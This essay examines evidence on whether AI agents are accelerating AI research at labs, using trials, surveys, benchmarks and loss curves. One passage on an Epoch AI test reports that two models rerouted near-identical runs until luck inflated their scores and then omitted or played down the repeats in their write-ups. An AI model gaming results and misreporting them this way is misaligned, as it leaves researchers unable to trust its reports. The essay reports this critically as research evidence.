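Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gave an early account of agents failing on unusual code. In 2025 he spent a little over a month building nanochat, a small system for training a chatbot. He tried using Claude Code and Codex but found them "net unhelpful", as he wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025).

Karpathy explained why in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Nanochat trains a model on eight chips, which have to keep combining their results. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine. The models kept trying to put the standard component back. They also added error checks he didn't want and used outdated functions, in effect pushing his code towards the way other people write it.

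He did let a model write some of nanochat in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well. He could check the result because he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood. But he thought models were poor at code that nobody had written before, which is what AI researchers are trying to write.

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In early 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as Willison recorded. By March he hadn't written a line of code in months, according to Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (2026). That month he described leaving an agent alone for two days to improve the training of a small language model in nanochat, a codebase agents had been little use with five months earlier. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster,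 Fortune (2026) reports. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster. In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

Better models probably explain most of this turnaround, but two other things had changed. Karpathy had made nanochat public, so later models could have learned from it. The job was also easier to judge, because in March the agent only had to improve a measurement, whereas in October Karpathy had wanted code arranged precisely as he liked it.

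A lab's private code is a cleaner test, because a model can't have learned it from the internet. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. In July, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder reported that the prompt was fairly underspecified. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

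An agent can work on code it has never seen because it can open the files, run the program and read the errors. It can't find what engineers never wrote down (the cold start problem), but it has the same problem with old bank software. Labs can also train models on their own tasks. So by mid-2026, unfamiliar code was a weak reason to expect agents to be much less useful in a lab than elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar ideas

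It is harder to test whether a model can develop a new idea, because if people already know an idea is good, the model may have read about it. Two groups of researchers got around this by giving agents a problem that people had recently solved and hiding the solution.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to each invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared any improvement with SDPO's.

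Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up left the repeats out, while Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A researcher using these agents would have had to check everything they reported, which would have taken up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

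Newer models had probably encountered SDPO already, so the idea wasn't new to them. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 with access to the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the idea's novelty can't fully explain why the first two models fell short.

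The test may understate how much AI helps inside a lab. Anthropic deliberately limited what the public Fable 5 can do on frontier AI development, and its own staff can use less restricted models. But that wouldn't explain Sol's result. SDPO is also a demanding comparison because it is a method that worked. Many human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would have found nothing as good.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could carry out whole research projects. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. The Personas paper was about the personalities that language models take on and how to control them. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data and how to detect when new data differ too much from the old. For each question, an agent running Claude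 Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the agent's paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Spent on running the agent | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| Spent on chips for experiments | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Agent's reviews of its own paper | 4, all rejections | 10, all rejections |
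| Works cited (original paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and the only fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents themselves. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

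The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, according to both sets of authors, and close to where the authors had started themselves. The agents went wrong when those ideas failed. In the TabPFN run, the agent considered six approaches and ruled all of them out within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

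Critical feedback didn't make the agents change direction. Their own reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also contributed nothing new. It had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

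Two projects are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also discloses that some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The coauthors disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The agents had less trouble finding a first idea than replacing it. Results were similar on *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific problems that scores originality separately from performance. Some agents found original approaches but couldn't make them robust enough to improve performance much.

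### New ideas with a score

Agents have done much better when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

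Every model gets the same test, so the growth from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude improved a lot at this kind of work. But it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The number depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and careful use of known tricks may account for much of the gain.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents did more of the thinking. The experiment tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Results were measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. For example, if the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong one could reach 80%,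 the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to just over 79%.

The agents worked a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people would work in a 40-hour week, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found a similar result for ten known faults in AI models, including deception, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents looked for training methods that reduced each fault, testing each method in about 30 minutes on a single chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it uses their best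 attempts and they could presumably make many more attempts than the researchers.

Having a score to improve isn't always enough. Epoch AI's agents also had one, but they started from a method that was already strong, so there was less room for improvement. A score can also be misleading, as it was when the agents raised theirs by luck and reported the result as progress.

### Choosing the next step

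Researchers spend much of their day on smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions, using real Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

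Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher went wrong. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure shows how often a model would beat researchers in their ordinary work. If researchers chose badly at half of these moments, a model with those success rates would beat them 42% of the time (half of 64% plus half of 20%). It would win more often than not only if they chose badly at more than about two thirds. This estimate is rough, because the 20% covers several models and not just the best, but the 64% clearly doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. It does suggest that Claude would be useful for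 a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when it is right.

People still provided most of the direction at OpenAI in 2026. High-level planning made up very little of its agents' output, though plans are short anyway. Stronger evidence is OpenAI's finding that researchers stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

This figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help, so it may make the agents look more independent than they were. It also counts a quick hint the same as a complete change of direction. OpenAI doesn't separate new research from routine work, so we can't tell from the interventions how much of the difficulty came from novelty. An agent might need just as much help with four hours of ordinary software work.

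### Untried scale

A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Anthropic's agents achieved a 97% result that didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model, but that model was also small. The best methods from Chen and colleagues' agents still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But reaching a model 1,000 times larger would take between four and five increases of that size, and a method could stop working at any of them.

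People face the same uncertainty, since no researcher has worked with a model bigger than any that exists. A lack of published examples therefore puts an agent at less of a disadvantage than it might seem. Some discoveries on small models also carry over to large ones. Muon, a training method that came out of a public contest to train a tiny model quickly, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

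The bigger problem for agents is that large experiments are expensive. Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments in two days because each one was small. A lab can't train its largest model 700 times, so someone has to decide which few experiments are worth running and whether a promising result on a small model is likely to hold on a larger one. Agents seem to be weaker at these decisions than at improving a score.

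Large-scale work also includes many problems where an agent can test its guesses quickly. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. Despite the number of jobs and the private code, Claude could quickly check whether each guess was right.

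### Is most research incremental?

Anthropic answers the novelty argument by saying that AI research rarely depends on brilliant new ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, labs can speed up a great deal even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because choosing them is a single-digit percentage of the work.

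The description of everyday research is believable, and it fits how heavily lab staff use agents. But a small share of the work can determine whether the rest is useful. The Personas agent chose its direction in five hours and then spent most of six days pursuing it. The engineering was fine, but the paper failed because the direction was poor. A lab that makes the same mistake with a large training run wastes far more than $1,500.

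When labs make models bigger, mistakes also cost the most and agents can try the fewest things. So "incremental" covers both work that agents do very well, such as speeding up a program, and work that still needs a lot of human judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures. The labs may know this about their own work, but they haven't published a breakdown.

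The novelty argument therefore fails for unfamiliar code. It holds best for new ideas that nobody can evaluate quickly, and it also holds for untried scale when a lab can't afford to test each guess. Lab staff who don't delegate this work to agents aren't being slow, because the adoption lag starts only once models can do the work. Ordinary firms do little research of this kind, so its novelty limits adoption more at a lab than at a bank.

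Labs can shrink this category without waiting for a model with better judgement. Anthropic's researchers chose the problem of weak models supervising strong ones and defined a way to score it, which made an open question specific enough for agents to work on for 800 hours. People had to do that first step, and if they had chosen the score badly, the agents would have worked toward the wrong goal. Labs can also reuse a good score with the next model.

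## Does heavy use mean that the work gets done faster?

AI almost certainly makes lab staff faster, but probably by less than they think. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. A year earlier, experienced programmers in a randomised trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Even knowing exactly how much faster people work wouldn't be enough to work out the pace of research.

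### The labs' own figures

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. The table puts them on one scale, where 1 means no change.

| Measure | Date | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their productivity with Claude, recalled a year later | August 2024 | 1.2 |
| Staff's estimate of their productivity with Claude | August 2025 | 1.5 |
| Merged pull requests per engineer per day, after the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code | 2025 | 1.67 |
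| Research staff's median estimate of their output with Mythos Preview | March 2026 | About 4 |
| Merged lines of code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Staff's informal estimates with internal models | By November 2026 | About 12 |

The first two rows come from the August 2025 survey of 132 staff. The gain rose from 20% to 50%, which Anthropic described as a more than twofold increase, but productivity itself rose by only a quarter (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Some people also gained much more than others. The 14% of respondents who said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity account for at least 14 of the 50 percentage points.

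Most of the reported gain was extra output rather than saved time. Some people spent more time on tasks they did with Claude, often because they had to debug its code or make sense of code they hadn't written. Respondents also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, such as dashboards, documentation and speculative experiments, wouldn't have happened without it. Claude was involved in 59% of their work, so about 16% of everything they did was extra. If that is also 16% of their output, it makes up nearly half of the 50% gain. The extra work has some value, but presumably less than the work people would have done anyway.

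The 67% rise in merged pull requests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it roughly matches the survey. But engineers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over the same months could have contributed to the rise.

The March 2026 poll covered 130 people from across Anthropic's research teams. They compared what they produced using Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That condition should exclude the dashboards and other extras, which makes the answer more useful than the one from 2025.

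Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the question's exact meaning, and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents also had to imagine working without AI, which some hadn't done for a long time, and they had used Mythos Preview for five weeks at most. But Anthropic finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. METR (2026) reports the fourfold figure alongside a gain of about twofold from its own survey, and notes that both come with strong warnings about how to interpret them.

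Merged code is a better measure than generated code, because someone or something has at least checked it. One of METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much useful work. The twelvefold figure is the weakest, because it comes from informal reports by staff. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares these reports with an estimate of how much faster staff would need to work to explain Anthropic's progress.

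### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best evidence against trusting such estimates comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who worked on established open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, breaking up big jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Otherwise, they might have used AI mostly on the tasks that suited it, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

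Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they needed about 80 minutes with it, but they needed 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their August 2025 estimate of 1.5 would fall to about 1, meaning no gain, and their March 2026 estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better models.

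The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. The gap between how the developers believed AI affected their speed and how it actually did is more striking than the slowdown.

### The follow-up

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It published the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks the following February (METR, 2026). A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time with AI.

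| Group | Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, developers from the original trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both new intervals include zero, so the timings alone don't establish that AI helped.

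METR thinks AI probably helped by more than this, because the developers who expected the most from it were dropping out. Many no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the original trial, and the lower rate probably also drove some away. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

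A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few of the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. Doing all ten takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the remaining nine take 18 hours either way, and AI appears to save no time.

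Coding agents had also made time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on something else while waiting can't easily say how long the first task took. And one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states the conclusion more strongly, saying the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends more on what developers told METR and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

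A trial inside a lab would answer the question much more directly. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, though they warn that these take far more effort than a survey. By mid-2026, lab researchers willing to give up their agents would probably have been even harder to find than willing open-source developers were.

### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

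Anthropic also used a staff survey as evidence about safety in its February 2026 risk report. The survey, which covered how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, was part of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

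When Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. In a survey this small, each answer changes the result by almost six percentage points. Yes-or-no questions also lose information, because a model that does most of a junior researcher's job gets the same "no" as one that does none of it.

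METR also objected, more fundamentally, that AI could speed up research a lot before it fully automates any of it. Someone whose output has quadrupled could truthfully answer that Claude can't replace a researcher, so a survey about replacement would miss the kind of gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic seems to have accepted at least some of the criticism, since METR expected it to change the public version of the report and wrote an updated review to cover those changes. The March poll, in which 130 respondents gave a numerical estimate, was already closer to what METR wanted.

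### Amdahl's law

Suppose that staff really do some of their work eight times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

If half of a 40-hour project is coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to 2.5, but the other 20 remain. The project then takes 22.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes 80% of the work eight times as fast, the project takes 12 hours, which is about 3.3 times as fast.

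| Share of work sped up | Twice as fast | Eight times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 20 |

If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI already makes coding eight times as fast, speeding it up further barely helps. Extending AI to other parts of the job helps much more. To make the researcher four times as productive overall, AI would have to make about 86% of the job eight times as fast, including a good deal of the reading, planning and discussion.

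Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code shouldn't be used as s in this formula, because merging eight times as much code in a day isn't the same as writing code eight times as fast. If each line still needed as much thought and discussion as before, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. Kwa makes this point in the same note that uses the eightfold figure to estimate a gain of 2.8 times per researcher.

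So engineers must now be doing less other work per line. They might be replacing some of that work with code, for instance by building three prototypes instead of debating which one to build. Or much of the extra code may matter less. One person replied to Kwa that they could test product ideas more quickly and cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

### More experiments at OpenAI

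The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than the amount of code. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and reached a record in August. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but also with more computing power.

The effects of extra chips and of agents are hard to separate because each may need the other. A researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments only if someone writes the code for them, and agents may have made that possible. In that case, both contributed to the increase. It would help to compare researchers who had similar amounts of computing but started using agents at different times.

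A ten-minute test and a week-long training run also each count as one experiment. If agents make small tests very easy to set up, people will run more of them, including some that weren't worth running. "Active experimenters" presumably excludes anyone whose work OpenAI had paused that summer, so the average could be a record even if the total wasn't.

OpenAI's data are therefore consistent with either a large or a small contribution from AI. The company itself expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

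### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A lab can also measure what its research produces. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published this measure for OpenAI's models. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that labs use loss to agree on common safety standards.

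In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Measurement problems could explain some of this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change GPT-4o made in how its models split text into tokens. If newer models read longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the scores would hide some of the improvement after GPT-4. The old rate would then look too slow, and the sevenfold ratio would be too large. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the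 curve could be an artefact. These concerns don't easily explain why loss started falling so fast in 2026, two years after GPT-4o.

Even if the fall is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, and a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research by people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud in similar terms. The company also had spare computing power by then, so it could quickly follow Spud with several larger models.

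The timing supports gw's view, at least for the start of the acceleration. OpenAI's median researcher was still using coding agents only modestly in January 2026. A model released in February or March must have depended mostly on research from 2025, before agents did much of the work. Agents could have contributed more to later models, but those models may also owe a lot to the same delayed fixes, and the loss curve alone can't show how much each contributed.

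Loss also doesn't measure a large part of AI research. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable, mostly through work done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares Anthropic's loss curve and points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on the discrepancy. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a better pretrained model doesn't always gain as much from reasoning at length. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean that AI research is moving seven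 times faster.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had accelerated its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.

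METR then spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The company's models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

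METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. But outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and only once, so the cause may have been the same kind of training rather than its use of Claude. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the present pace to AI. Claude's role did grow a great deal in between,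 as it still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026.

If METR is right, Amdahl's law implies that for research as a whole to go twice as fast, the people doing it must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, estimates how much more. AI models improve through better algorithms and more computing for training. If each used to provide half of the progress and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

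Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is unchanged, the rate of progress grows with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates four to nine times, allowing for some uncertainty. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report.

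In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, though he thinks a shortage could still do so later.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller number starting from METR's 1.4. If 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Algorithms would have to improve 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, which takes only 2.2 to 2.7 times as much work, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is near Kwa's 2.8 and METR's survey, and well below what Anthropic's staff report for themselves. Because the calculation squares the speedup in algorithms, a modest disagreement about how fast the models are improving becomes a very large one about how much faster people are working.

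## Are labs faster because they are labs, or because they are young software companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be quick to adopt AI even if they had to buy it from someone else. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has decades of old software that an agent would have to work through. Both have plenty of money and employ many programmers, whose work suits coding agents unusually well. Comparing them with the average firm mixes the effects of these traits with the effect of owning the model.

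If the labs are ahead because they are young and employ many programmers, software teams elsewhere should be able to keep up with Anthropic by using public models, while an older developer such as Google should fall behind. If owning the model matters more, Google should be close to Anthropic and the outside teams should trail both. The published figures look more like the second pattern, but the companies measure AI use so differently that the gap could be much smaller than it appears.

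### The same tool inside and outside OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues provide the fairest comparison available, because it covers people doing the same job with the same tool. In June 2026, the average engineer at OpenAI's business customers produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. The average engineer at OpenAI had passed 90% by March. Having more programmers can't explain this gap, since both figures cover only engineers. The gap was even wider for lawyers, at 1.9% outside OpenAI and more than 85% inside it.

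The average outside OpenAI is low mainly because many engineers didn't use Codex at all. The engineers who did use it used it so heavily that Codex produced 88.3% of tokens from customers' engineers. So some engineers elsewhere had already moved most of their AI use to agents, and OpenAI was unusual because nearly everyone there had. Its staff also ran more agents at once. During one week in June, 10.7% of OpenAI's users never ran two at the same time, compared with 67.4% of users at its business customers.

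Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's use in the second half of 2025 was quite similar to its customers' use in June 2026, which puts the customers roughly five to 11 months behind. The customers were catching up quickly. The average outside engineer's Codex share had grown fivefold since the start of the year.

The data probably overstate the lag because they leave out other companies' tools. An engineer who writes code with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question counts as someone who doesn't use agents. That must be common, since Claude Code was the most popular AI tool in a survey of developers in early 2026. OpenAI's staff have much less reason to use a competitor's agent.

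Some of the remaining gap comes from things any company could do, though free use of the newest models is harder to copy. OpenAI ran training sessions as part of a wider effort to get its departments to use Codex. The Next Web cautions that near-universal use of a tool at the company selling it isn't the same as ordinary demand. The job-search company Indeed raised AI adoption among its engineers from 25% to 97% with a voluntary course and support from managers, according to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026).

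### Software teams that use public models

DX sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its report covers more than 500 organisations. AI wrote 24% of their code in the last quarter of 2025, 34% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second. DX's earlier reports gave lower figures for the first two of these quarters, 22% and 27.4%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the share clearly grew fast.

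Young companies don't seem to be far ahead of the others in DX's sample. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the median share of AI-authored code is around 50% for organisations of every size. Size is only a rough proxy for age, but if start-ups were far ahead, the smallest organisations should have a higher median. The companies in the sample are more interested than average in measuring developers' work, and perhaps in new tools too.

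Technology companies haven't had a clear lead over traditional ones, such as retailers and manufacturers, either. In *AI-assisted engineering*, a DX report on the first quarter of 2026, Reock found higher adoption at the traditional companies. The median traditional organisation also spent more on AI coding in the third quarter of 2025, $4,300 against about $1,400 for technology companies. By the second quarter of 2026, technology companies had caught up, at about $45,000 against $43,000 for traditional ones. These totals aren't adjusted for the number of developers, so they are weak evidence about individual engineers, but they still make it less plausible that being a software company is enough to put a firm ahead.

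DX estimates the share of AI-written code by asking developers and averaging their answers within each company. A lab that counts lines of code could get a different number for the same team. Suppose one developer writes 900 lines, 90% of them with AI, and another writes 100 lines, 10% of them with AI. The average of their two shares is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of the code. If heavy users of AI produce most of the code at DX's companies, much of the apparent gap between 52% and Anthropic's 80% could come from the difference in method.

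Other sources use looser definitions. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code. Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output* reports that Jellyfish found 64% of the companies in its data wrote most of their code with AI assistance. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's, because an engineer who accepts a few suggestions and rewrites them has still had assistance.

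### An old software company with new tools

Microsoft is about 50 years old and has a lot of old code. In early 2026 it gave its engineers two agents that run in the terminal, its own Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of these engineers from January to April, using activity records rather than surveys.

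How long engineers had worked at Microsoft barely affected whether they tried Copilot CLI, but their colleagues' use of it mattered far more. If more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than if none had. For example, a 5% chance would become about 14%. Similar engineers tend to work together, which may explain part of the difference. But if colleagues' influence explains much of it, a lab has an advantage once most of its staff use agents, and so does any start-up where everyone already does.

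Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that early adopters of new coding agents at Microsoft merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. They compared these engineers with others who used neither tool. Anthropic's before-and-after comparison from 2025 showed a 67% rise. The gap suggests that Anthropic may have gained more, but nobody has measured both companies the same way. Microsoft's engineers already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so the Microsoft study measured only what the new agents added.

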